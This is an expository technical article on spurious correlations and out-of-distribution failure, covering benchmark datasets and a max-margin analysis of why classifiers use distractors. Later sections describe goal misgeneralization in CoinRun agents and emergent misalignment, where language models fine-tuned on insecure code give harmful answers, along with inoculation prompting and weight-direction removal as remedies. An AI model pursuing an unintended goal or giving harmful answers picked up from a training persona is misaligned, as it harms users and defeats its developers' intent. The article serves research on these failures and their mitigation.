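# Spurious correlations and out-of-distribution failure in neural networks

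## What a spurious correlation is and how extrapolation is tested

A neural network learns to classify by adjusting many internal weights until its outputs match the labels, which are the correct answers for a set of training examples. Networks often do well on new examples that resemble the old ones and badly on examples that don't. A common explanation is that the network relied on a spurious correlation, meaning it used a feature that happened to accompany the label in training but no longer did at test. Researchers apply this explanation to large general-purpose systems as well as small classifiers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a set of picture questions covering 124 types of spurious correlation, on which the best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% correctly. The questions started out as mistakes made by one such model, GPT-4o, so the figure describes hard cases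 rather than ordinary use.

In the stock example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most cows in a photo collection stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network could reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it would then fail on a cow at the beach. This is a thought experiment, though people sometimes retell it as a real one, and there is a real observation behind it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, the tagger returned labels such as "water" and "beach", and the closest it came was "mammal".

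Beery and colleagues also measured the failure, since a few photographs are weak evidence. They trained a network on wildlife pictures from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest and tested it both at those sites and at nine others. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the rates to 8% and 20%, but the error at new sites was still more than double. A correlation between background and species is only one possible cause of this gap.

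### The two-by-two table

Suppose the photo collection holds 500 cows and 500 camels, on two kinds of ground:

| | Grass (distractor = 1) | Sand (distractor = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow (class 0) | 450 | 50 |
| Camel (class 1) | 50 | 450 |

The animal is the *discriminant*, the feature that determines the correct label in training and at test. The background is the *distractor*, a feature that does not determine the label but may correlate with it in the training data. Both terms come from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022). Examples that have the same values of both features form a *group*, so two binary features give four groups. The majority groups are cows on grass and camels on sand, and the minority groups are cows on sand and camels on grass, where each background appears with the label it does not usually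 accompany.

When the classes have equal size, two numbers fix the proportions of the whole table. The first, π0, is the share of class 0 with distractor value 1: the share of cows on grass, or 450/500 = 0.9. The second, π1, is the same share in class 1: the share of camels on grass, or 50/500 = 0.1. Dasgupta and colleagues write the correlation coefficient between discriminant and distractor in terms of these two:

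ρ = α / √(β(1 − β)), with α = (π0 − π1)/2 and β = (π0 + π1)/2

Here β is the share of all pictures with grass in them, and α is half the difference between the share of cow pictures with grass and the share of camel pictures with grass. For the table above, α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, so ρ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. ρ would be 0 if grass were equally common behind both animals, and 1 if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand. The sign is a convention. ρ is positive when distractor value 1 is more common in class 0, whereas the textbook coefficient would be negative for features coded this way.

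However, ρ alone does not determine π0 and π1. Suppose half the cows stand on grass and no camels do. Then π0 = 0.5 and π1 = 0, so α = β = 0.25 and ρ ≈ 0.58. A collection with 79% of the cows and 21% of the camels on grass has the same ρ, but only in this second collection does a learner see camels on grass. Dasgupta and colleagues found that learners trained on tables with equal ρ can extrapolate quite differently. Their three training conditions are three choices of π0 and π1.

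### Training, testing and the worst group

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It looks for the model f that minimises the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label and ℓ a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. Every picture counts the same. The 50 cows on sand make up a twentieth of the sum, and nothing in the formula distinguishes an answer based on the animal from one based on the ground.

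Suppose a classifier looks only at the background. An *in-distribution* test uses new pictures with the same proportions as the training set, and the classifier gets 90% of them right. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test uses pictures from a different distribution. The classifier's accuracy falls to 50% if half of each kind of animal is on each kind of ground, and to 10% if the training proportions are reversed. A classifier that classifies by the animal itself scores 100% on all three tests.

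An OOD score depends heavily on the mix of groups in the test, so researchers often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For the background classifier it is 0%, whatever the mix. The measure's drawbacks are that somebody has to know which distractor matters and record its value for every test picture, and that the worst group is often small.

*Extrapolation* means prediction on inputs outside the training data. A standard geometric definition counts a point as inside when it lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie in this hull. Images have many more dimensions than that, so the definition would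 count practically every test picture as extrapolation. A more useful definition, based on the groups in the table, is that a learner extrapolates when it meets a combination of features that it never saw together in training. Testing on camels on grass then requires extrapolation if the training set had no such pictures. If it had 50, the test only makes a rare combination common.

### Several meanings of "spurious"

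In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when it is not causal, but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. Machine learning researchers have mostly moved away from this meaning. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) sorted 287 papers by why they objected to a correlation. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, in 104 that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it involves social or ethical harm, and in 53 that a human would not reason that way. Only 12 based the objection on causation. Some papers were counted more than once.

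A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. In an example from Bell and Wang, the brightness of the night correlates with the range of the tide because the phase of the moon drives both. Shining a lamp on the sea will not move the water, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. Arjovsky and colleagues, however, call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. This one is not spurious by their definition, because it will still hold next year. Whether a designer wants it depends on the task, and someone who needs a rough tide forecast might use it.

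In natural language inference, a system judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the training sentences often produced contradictions by negating the original, so "not" became a strong sign of contradiction, and researchers list it as a spurious feature. But Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that "not" causally affects the label, since the contradiction may disappear when the word is deleted. In a film review, by contrast, replacing the director's name doesn't change the verdict. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the feature to an example with some other label would produce the label in question. They concede that this definition may be too strict, since context can alter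 the effect of nearly any word.

A causal test can also apply to the model itself. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalises the idea that a prediction should stay the same when someone intervenes only on the distractor. Identifying the harmful correlations still takes knowledge of the subject, because correlations alone don't show which features should leave the prediction unchanged. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing it would not affect the label, and can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing it would.

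Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is a distractor if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but it is the discriminant if the task is to classify the birds in the same photographs by habitat.

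From here on, "spurious correlation" means ρ, the correlation coefficient between discriminant and distractor in the training data, which need not hold at test. The designer's intentions affect the definition only through the choice of discriminant. A correlation can be spurious even if it is small, the network does not use it, and it does no damage. It can also be perfect (ρ = 1). *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) rules out perfect correlations by requiring that a distractor value occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. Their objection seems right, and some of the most informative experiments use a perfect correlation.

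### Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

Three image datasets recur in the literature. One is *Waterbirds*, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while the test set splits each class evenly between the two. The group sizes in *Mind the GAP* (2024) range from 3,498 landbirds on land to 56 waterbirds on land, giving ρ ≈ 0.87 (calculated with the general correlation coefficient rather than the formula above, because the classes are unequal in size). An ERM network averaged 97.3% accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but scored 60.0% on its worst group. *SpurLens* (2025) reports gaps on Waterbirds even for multimodal language models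 not trained on it, but warns that the artificial look of the pasted images may cause errors in such models.

*CelebA* is a collection of celebrity faces. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the distractor. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. If the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set, the second figure is a rough estimate based on about 74 correct answers. At ρ ≈ 0.31, the correlation is far weaker than in Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy is lower. This is a reason to doubt that the size of ρ alone predicts the size of the failure, although the two tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

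Arjovsky and colleagues built *Colored MNIST* from a standard set of handwritten digits. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and the rest as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second and 10% in the test set. An ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while a network that saw only grey digits scored 73.0% at test. Because of the flipped labels, a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time, which makes shape a weaker clue than colour in training. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the type of bird always matches the label.

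### Why the training data do not settle the question

In the cow and camel example with empty minority groups, every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. Four groups with two possible answers each can be labelled in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The training data fix the answer for two groups, which leaves 2² = 4 labellings that fit perfectly. One depends only on the animal and another only on the background. A third answers "camel" only for a camel on sand, and the fourth answers "cow" only for a cow on grass. These labellings differ only on the minority groups, so more photographs of the same kind will never rule any of them out.

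Adding cows on sand fills a third group and leaves two candidate labellings, which differ in how they classify a camel on grass. Filling all four groups leaves only one labelling in principle. But a network receives pixels rather than group numbers, and it can memorize a few dozen minority pictures without learning anything that helps it classify new ones. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but scored 60.0% on its worst test group.

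Validating on held-out training data does not solve the problem, because the held-out pictures come from the same distribution. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) bounds how often any selection rule that uses only in-distribution data, including cross-validation, can pick the right one of two candidate processes. The bound becomes uninformative once the sample is large enough. The older "no free lunch" theorems apply at every sample size, but they make the stranger assumption that all possible labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the labels of unseen inputs, so every algorithm does equally well on those inputs.

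Real data are more orderly than that, and learners succeed by favouring some patterns over others. This preference is usually called an *inductive bias*. It can favour a particular feature, as when people sort objects by shape more readily than by colour, or it can come from the mathematics of training, as in a max-margin classifier, which picks the smallest weights that keep the classes a fixed distance apart. The preference does not follow from logic. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that researchers commonly justify an inductive bias by its earlier successes, which is itself an inference from seen cases to unseen ones.

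Two networks with the same training data and the same training error can therefore give different answers for the cow on the beach. Nobody specifies a modern network's inductive bias in advance, and it is hard to infer from the weights. Dasgupta and colleagues study the network much as a psychologist studies a human subject. They control which combinations it sees in training, show it a new one, and record its answer.

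## The case that spurious correlations cause the failures

The usual explanation for a network that fails on the cow at the beach is an argument with three premises:

1. The training data contain a correlation between the discriminant and a distractor.
2. Training on those data makes the network rely on the distractor.
3. The correlation disappears or reverses at test.

The conclusion is that the network fails at test. Each premise can be false while the other two hold. A network may classify by the animal even though 90% of the cows it saw in training stood on grass. Relying on the grass may also do no harm, if all the new pictures come from the same farms. The network can also fail for some other reason. Beach photographs are brighter than pasture photographs, so a network that never used the background might still misclassify a cow in strong glare.

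People who give this explanation often run together four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency: such a correlation is enough to make a network fail | Take a task the network handles well, plant a distractor that correlates with the label, and reverse the correlation at test |
| Necessity: networks fail only when there is such a correlation | Train with ρ = 0 and look for OOD failures anyway |
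| Size: the larger ρ is, the worse the failure | Vary ρ and hold everything else fixed, then hold ρ fixed and vary everything else |
| Share: such correlations account for most failure on natural data | Measure the loss of accuracy on natural test data, neutralise the distractors, and see how much of the loss goes away |

None of these claims follows from another. For example, arsenic is sufficient to kill a person, but it explains few deaths. The experiments below mostly test sufficiency, though some also provide evidence about size. Because the experimenters add the distractor, we can't infer from the results how often natural data contain a comparably harmful one.

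### Raising the correlation in a digit task

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, chose a task that should be easy. The classifier had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, as in Colored MNIST, but no labels were flipped, so the digit always determined the label. The researchers turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the two classes perfectly. They then added a distractor feature, which was either +100 or −100, and fitted a max-margin classifier.

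In training, the distractor agreed with the label with probability p. When the classes have equal size, π0 = p and π1 = 1 − p, so the formula for the correlation coefficient reduces to

ρ = 2p − 1.

Raising p from 0.5 to 1.0 therefore raises ρ from 0 to 1. In the test images, the distractor never agreed with the label, so every image belonged to a minority group. Accuracy on these images fell as p rose. Results were similar with photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures.

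This is better evidence for sufficiency than Colored MNIST, where the flipped labels gave any learner a good reason to use colour. Here the digit alone was enough for a perfect score in training, and the classifier used the distractor anyway. (The paper's explanation turns on how much larger the weights must be to fit many images than to fit a few.)

A linear classifier on random features is very different from a modern network, but Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines drawn through the images. The colours matched the correct class in half of the training images and one of the other nine classes in the rest. Accuracy dropped by roughly 10 percentage points or more when the colours no longer went with the class.

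### A handful of examples can be enough

The premises don't specify how common the distractor has to be. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) looked for the lower limit. They took three image datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures each, chose one class as the target, and added a fixed pattern to some of its pictures, varying the number from none to several thousand. Some patterns were small, such as a square in the corner, and others were random noise spread over the whole picture.

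To test whether a network had learned the association, they added the same pattern to test pictures and measured the change in the predicted probability of the target class. Their score is the fraction of test pictures for which that probability rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of altered training pictures went from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes. In some cases a single altered picture was enough. Small patterns generally had less effect than noise. On CIFAR-10 the networks learned the association even though the training procedure repeatedly shifted the pictures, which also moved the pattern.

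Accuracy also dropped significantly on test pictures with the pattern, though it hardly changed on ordinary ones. The higher score alone would not show a failure, since a probability can rise by 0.1 without changing the answer. How much harm the drop in accuracy does depends entirely on the third premise, because almost nobody will notice it if the pattern stays as rare at test as it was in training.

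These results cast some doubt on the claim about size. Suppose three pictures out of 60,000 have the pattern, and all three belong to a class that makes up a tenth of the data. The general correlation coefficient ρ is then only about 0.02, because hardly any picture has the pattern. But among the pictures that do have it, the pattern predicts the class perfectly, so the training data contain no counterexample. A network can therefore come to rely on a rare distractor even when ρ is close to zero.

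### CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The coin's location is the discriminant, and the right-hand end of the level is the distractor. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

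This failure is hard to measure because an agent heading right often bumps into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 randomised levels, but it may not have been trying to get the coin in all of them. To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even their agents trained only with coins at the far right missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

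Next they varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. At 0% the agents failed as described. At 2%, the smallest nonzero share tested, they did far better, and larger shares brought further improvement.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, filled in that range with three maze games, in which the share of levels that broke the correlation ran from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training kept failing at shares well above zero, and the share it needed depended on the game:

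| Game | Intended goal | Distractor | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Right-hand end of the level | 2% or less |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top-left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Keys | About 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few counterexamples may not be enough. They scale the rewards so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1, and call the share of training levels that break the correlation α. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some ε of the best possible average. If α ≤ ε, training could therefore produce the corner-seeking agent, but whether it does depends on the inductive bias.

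They also tested a remedy that follows from this argument. Instead of drawing training levels at random, they favoured those on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that runs to the corner, those tend to be levels where the cheese is somewhere else. In the corner game, every version of this method succeeded when 1% of the levels broke the correlation, while ordinary training still failed. This supports the second premise, because the agents stopped relying on the corner when they trained more often on levels where the cheese was elsewhere.

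The counterexamples need not cover every test case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the CoinRun experiment in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. At test, the agent found coins anywhere in the level, even though going right had been a good strategy throughout training.

Langosco and colleagues call a correlated substitute goal necessary for this kind of failure but "by no means sufficient", because an agent may learn the intended goal anyway. The goal is necessary because of their definition, which covers only failures in which the agent competently pursues the wrong thing. An agent that did well in training must have been pursuing something that correlated with reward. An agent that falls into a pit on an unfamiliar level has also failed out of distribution, but their definition excludes it, so their argument doesn't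 show that OOD failures in general require such a goal.

### Planting correlations in language models

Language models have seen so much text before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) that they might ignore a spurious pattern in a few thousand new examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The experimenters filtered the training data so that reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all other reviews had 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with tags for the topics it mentioned, which made the correlation easier to learn. The test data had the opposite correlation.

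Over at least ten training runs, the fine-tuned model did much worse on the reversed test than a model trained on data without the correlation. The model could already process reviews before fine-tuning, so the result is evidence that a spurious correlation is enough to cause failure even when a model starts with a good representation of the discriminant.

In the intervention named in the paper's title, the experimenters added a sentence to each training prompt to tell the model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. They left the sentence out at test. The best version of the sentence recovered most of the lost accuracy. Sentences about the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and at test.

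Wichers and colleagues sketch an explanation. Let T be the strength of some trait in the model's answers, here its tendency to rate ambiance reviews higher. Their rough model is

T(after) − T(before) = k (T* − T(prompted)).

The left side is the change that training causes in the model's ordinary behaviour, without the added sentence. T* is the strength of the trait in the training answers, T(prompted) is its strength when the untrained model reads the added sentence, and k measures how well changes carry over from prompted to ordinary use. If the sentence alone raises the trait to T*, the right side is zero because training has no more of the trait to add. The equation predicts that sentences which produce more of the trait before training will protect better against the model learning it. In the review task, the correlation between the strength of the trait a sentence produced before training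 and the protection it gave was 0.90.

However, the model may still have learned the association and tied it to the prompt. When the experimenters restored a sentence about ambiance to the prompt at test time, the model trained with such sentences relied on the tag more than the model trained without them. The intervention affected when the model used the tag, but the model could still use it.

#### Larger doses do not always do more damage

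Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied the dose. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a planted pattern. In ordinary fine-tuning the model imitates good answers. In a second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table gives accuracy at the two doses, averaged over the three models:

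| Task | Planted pattern | Ordinary: 10% → 90% | DPO: 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | The preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Questions about a document | Answers come from the later part of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Questions about a document | Good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Arithmetic | Good answers contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
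| Arithmetic | All correct results lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% |

The amount of contamination does not consistently predict the damage. If it did, the second number in each pair would be clearly lower, but that happens only in the first two rows under ordinary fine-tuning. Elsewhere accuracy barely changes, except in one case where it rises by ten points.

This is weaker evidence against the claim about size than it seems. The tests covered a wider range of questions than the training data, but they did not include questions where the pattern would lead to a wrong answer. A model that has learned to put "the" or "number" into its arithmetic loses no accuracy if the sum is still right, so the third premise may be false for those rows. The worst collapse is the one that least resembles a spurious correlation in the sense used here. A model trained on data where "no answer"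 is correct nine times out of ten may learn to give that response to every question, even when the question contains no distractor.

#### Personas that come along with the data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute this to a spurious correlation in the training data. The instructions for generating the code had asked for hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example also reflected a malicious persona. Betley and colleagues also ran a control that presented the same insecure code in an educational setting, and the harmful answers did not appear. This fits the explanation well,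 since only the framing changed.

To remove the effect, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune a model twice. After the first run, they find the direction in which the weights changed most in each part of the network they trained. They assume this direction carries the persona, because a real task such as coding involves many skills and should spread its changes over many directions. They then start again from the original model and, at every step, subtract the part of the update that lies along that direction. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed all the misaligned answers they had measured and kept 98% of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning produced. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth.

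These results are good evidence that models pick up whatever accompanies the task. They can't be used to test the claim about size, because ρ is undefined here. A correlation coefficient requires both features to vary, and every example in the insecure-code data has both the task and the persona. The two are correlated only when this data is compared with the text the model saw earlier.

Inoculation prompts also reduce emergent misalignment on standard tests, but they have the same limit as in the restaurant reviews. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested, the models gave misaligned answers under various other instructions, including a harmless one.

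### What changes along with ρ

There is a problem with reading the digit curve as the effect of ρ alone. With n training images, two classes of equal size and a distractor that takes each value equally often, each group has a size fixed by ρ:

- each majority group has n(1 + ρ)/4 images
- each minority group has n(1 − ρ)/4 images

For the 1,000 cows and camels, ρ = 0 means 250 pictures in each group. At ρ = 0.8 there are 50 cows on sand, and at ρ = 1 there are none. As ρ rises, accuracy on cows on sand might fall because grass has become a better clue, or because the training set has too few cows on sand for the network to learn what they look like, and the curve would slope the same way in either case.

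CoinRun has the same problem in an extreme form. When the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rises from 0% to 2%, the coin still lies at the far right in about 98% of levels, so the correlation hardly changes. But the agent, which had never seen a coin anywhere else, now occasionally does, and its behaviour changes a great deal. That looks more like an effect of the counterexamples than of the strength of the correlation.

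Nagarajan and colleagues partly separated the two explanations. They made two copies of every training image, one with a distractor that agreed with the label and one with a distractor that disagreed, so that ρ was 0. For a second training set, they repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. In the two-class digit task, this raises ρ to about 0.82 without removing any minority images. Neural networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable to changes in the distractor at test, both with digits and with CIFAR-10 pictures, so a shortage of distinct minority images can't fully explain the failures. But in the original curve, the imbalance grew as the minority images disappeared, and the duplication experiment does not establish how much of the fall in accuracy was due to each. It also does not establish whether two training sets with the same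 ρ would lead to the same amount of failure.

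## Why training picks up a distractor it does not need

In the digit experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues, the classifier used a distractor it did not need. The discriminant was perfectly reliable and a linear boundary was enough to use it, while the distractor was less reliable. Two common explanations therefore don't fit this result. One is that the discriminant is noisy, as in Colored MNIST, so even the best possible classifier for the training data would use the distractor. The other is that the distractor is easier to learn than the discriminant, so training finds it first.

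A stripped-down version of the cow and camel data makes the puzzle worse. Code cows as +1 and camels as −1, and grass as +1 and sand as −1, so that every picture is one of four points. A linear classifier computes

u × (animal) + v × (ground)

and answers "cow" if the result is positive. Multiplying the result by the correct label gives the picture's *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right. The max-margin classifier has the smallest u² + v² of all the classifiers that give every training picture a margin of at least 1.

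Pictures in the majority groups have a margin of u + v, and those in the minority groups have a margin of u − v. Both margins must be at least 1, so u must be at least 1 + |v|. The smallest weights that satisfy this are u = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier ignores the ground. This is true for every agreement rate p below 1, because a single cow on sand imposes the same condition as 500. The solution changes only at p = 1, where there are no minority pictures and the smallest weights are u = v = 0.5.

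Max-margin classifiers matter here because ordinary training tends towards them. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)). They proved that if some linear boundary separates the classes, the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin classifier, even though the loss has no term for the size of the weights. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, and the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Convergence is very slow, with the difference in direction shrinking only like 1/ln t after t steps.

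### Tasks that should be easy

To find out what the four points leave out, Nagarajan and colleagues looked for failures in tasks that a classifier ought to find easy. They imposed five constraints, each of which excludes a less fundamental reason for failure:

| Constraint | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|
| The discriminant predicts the label perfectly | A noisy discriminant leaves the distractor with useful extra information |
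| The discriminant has the same distribution in training and at test | The test animals are harder to recognise, for instance because something hides part of them |
| Within each class, discriminant and distractor are independent | The two form a neat joint pattern in training, such as a sum that is always 1 for cows and −1 for camels |
| There is one distractor, and it takes two values in training | Many weak distractors add up to a perfect clue |
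| The input lists the discriminant and the distractor separately | One input feature mixes the two, so a classifier that uses it for the discriminant also picks up the distractor |

The four-point data and the digit task both meet all five constraints. Real photographs probably break several at once. Nagarajan and colleagues concede that the second constraint looks unrealistic, but a failure that occurs when all five hold must have a cause other than a broken constraint. They found two such causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

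### Geometric skew

In the four-point data, every cow is equally easy to recognise. Real cows vary, and a larger collection contains more that are hard to recognise. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to increasingly large sets of digit images, without any distractor, and found that the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew with the number of images. The same happened with images from two CIFAR-10 classes.

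Let w_all be the smallest weights on the discriminant features alone that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the smallest that do so for the minority groups. If the minority groups are small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, and this gap is called the geometric skew. A classifier that uses the distractor for the majority and the discriminant features mainly for the few exceptions can therefore have smaller weights than one that uses the discriminant features throughout.

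For a worked example, suppose the majority pictures have a discriminant of ±1 and the minority pictures ±3, because the few animals on the unusual ground happen to be easy to recognise. The distractor is still ±1. The conditions are now

- u + v ≥ 1 for the majority groups
- 3u − v ≥ 1 for the minority groups

The weights (1, 0) satisfy both conditions, with u² + v² = 1. But (0.5, 0.5) also satisfies both, with u² + v² = 0.5, and no pair with a smaller sum satisfies the first condition. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the ground as much weight as the animal. An ordinary cow moved from grass to sand then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is on the boundary. With a distractor of ±2 and minority pictures at ±5, the weights are (1/3, 1/3) and the moved cow scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the classifier labels it a camel.

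This calculation doesn't involve the agreement rate p. At p = 0.9, both this example and the four-point data have ρ = 0.8, yet the max-margin classifier ignores the distractor in one and relies heavily on it in the other. Max-margin classifiers trained on datasets with the same ρ can therefore fail to very different degrees.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Write r for the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. For any task that meets the five constraints, with a distractor of ±1, the max-margin classifier's weight on the distractor satisfies

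1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

For the upper bound, a positive v reduces the margin on the minority groups, so the discriminant has to give them a margin of 1 + v, which takes a norm of at least (1 + v)‖w_min‖. The whole classifier's norm can't exceed ‖w_all‖, because otherwise the classifier that uses only the discriminant would have a smaller norm. Hence 1 + v ≤ 1/r. The proof of the lower bound uses a classifier built from the distractor and w_min, whose norm is about √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²). A classifier with v below 1 must get a margin of at least 1 − v from the discriminant on every example, which takes a norm of at least (1 − v)‖w_all‖. If ‖w_all‖ is much larger than ‖w_min‖, this classifier can have the smaller norm only when v is close to 1.

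When the minority groups are as hard to fit as the whole training set, r is close to 1 and v must be close to 0. As the minority groups disappear, r approaches 0 and v must be about 1 or more. Flipping the distractor then lowers the margin by 2, which turns a margin of 1 into −1. This explains the falling curve in the digit task, where raising ρ also removed minority images. The bounds are loose between these extremes. In the worked example, where r = 1/3, they allow v to be anywhere from about −0.15 to 2, and its true value is 0.5. The full lower bound has a correction term, which is negligible only if the distractor or ‖w_all‖ is large.

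Nagarajan and colleagues take the growth of the norms as given, though they suspect it happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) develop this idea in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. A max-margin boundary lies halfway between the nearest edges of the two classes, and those edges depend on the most extreme examples. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly √(2 ln n), or 2.8 for 50 draws and 3.5 for 450, so the examples in a large group tend to extend further towards the boundary than those in a small one. With a uniform distribution, the largest draw is close to the maximum for both sample sizes, and their theorems imply that unequal group sizes do no harm. Geometric skew therefore depends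 on the shape of the data distribution as well as on the number of minority examples.

The effect also appears outside image data. Nagarajan and colleagues used records of people's height, weight and habits to predict whether they had a lower or higher level of obesity. Use of public transport hardly correlated with the label in the original data, and a max-margin classifier got every test case right. They then drew a biased training set in which public transport use matched the label for 581 people and didn't match it for 10. A classifier trained on this set was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the two matched and 57.2% accurate where they didn't.

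### Statistical skew

Gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier only in the limit of infinite training. On the four-point data, that classifier gives the distractor no weight, but when Nagarajan and colleagues ran gradient descent on those data, the distractor still had a noticeable weight after long training, and the weight was larger for larger p.

The exact solution is simple if the loss is e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss, and the steps are very small. The average loss is

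p e^(−(u+v)) + (1 − p) e^(−(u−v)),

where the first term comes from the majority groups and the second from the minority groups. Gradient descent changes u + v and u − v independently:

- d(u + v)/dt = 2p e^(−(u+v))
- d(u − v)/dt = 2(1 − p) e^(−(u−v))

Starting from zero weights, the solutions are

- u + v = ln(1 + 2pt)
- u − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

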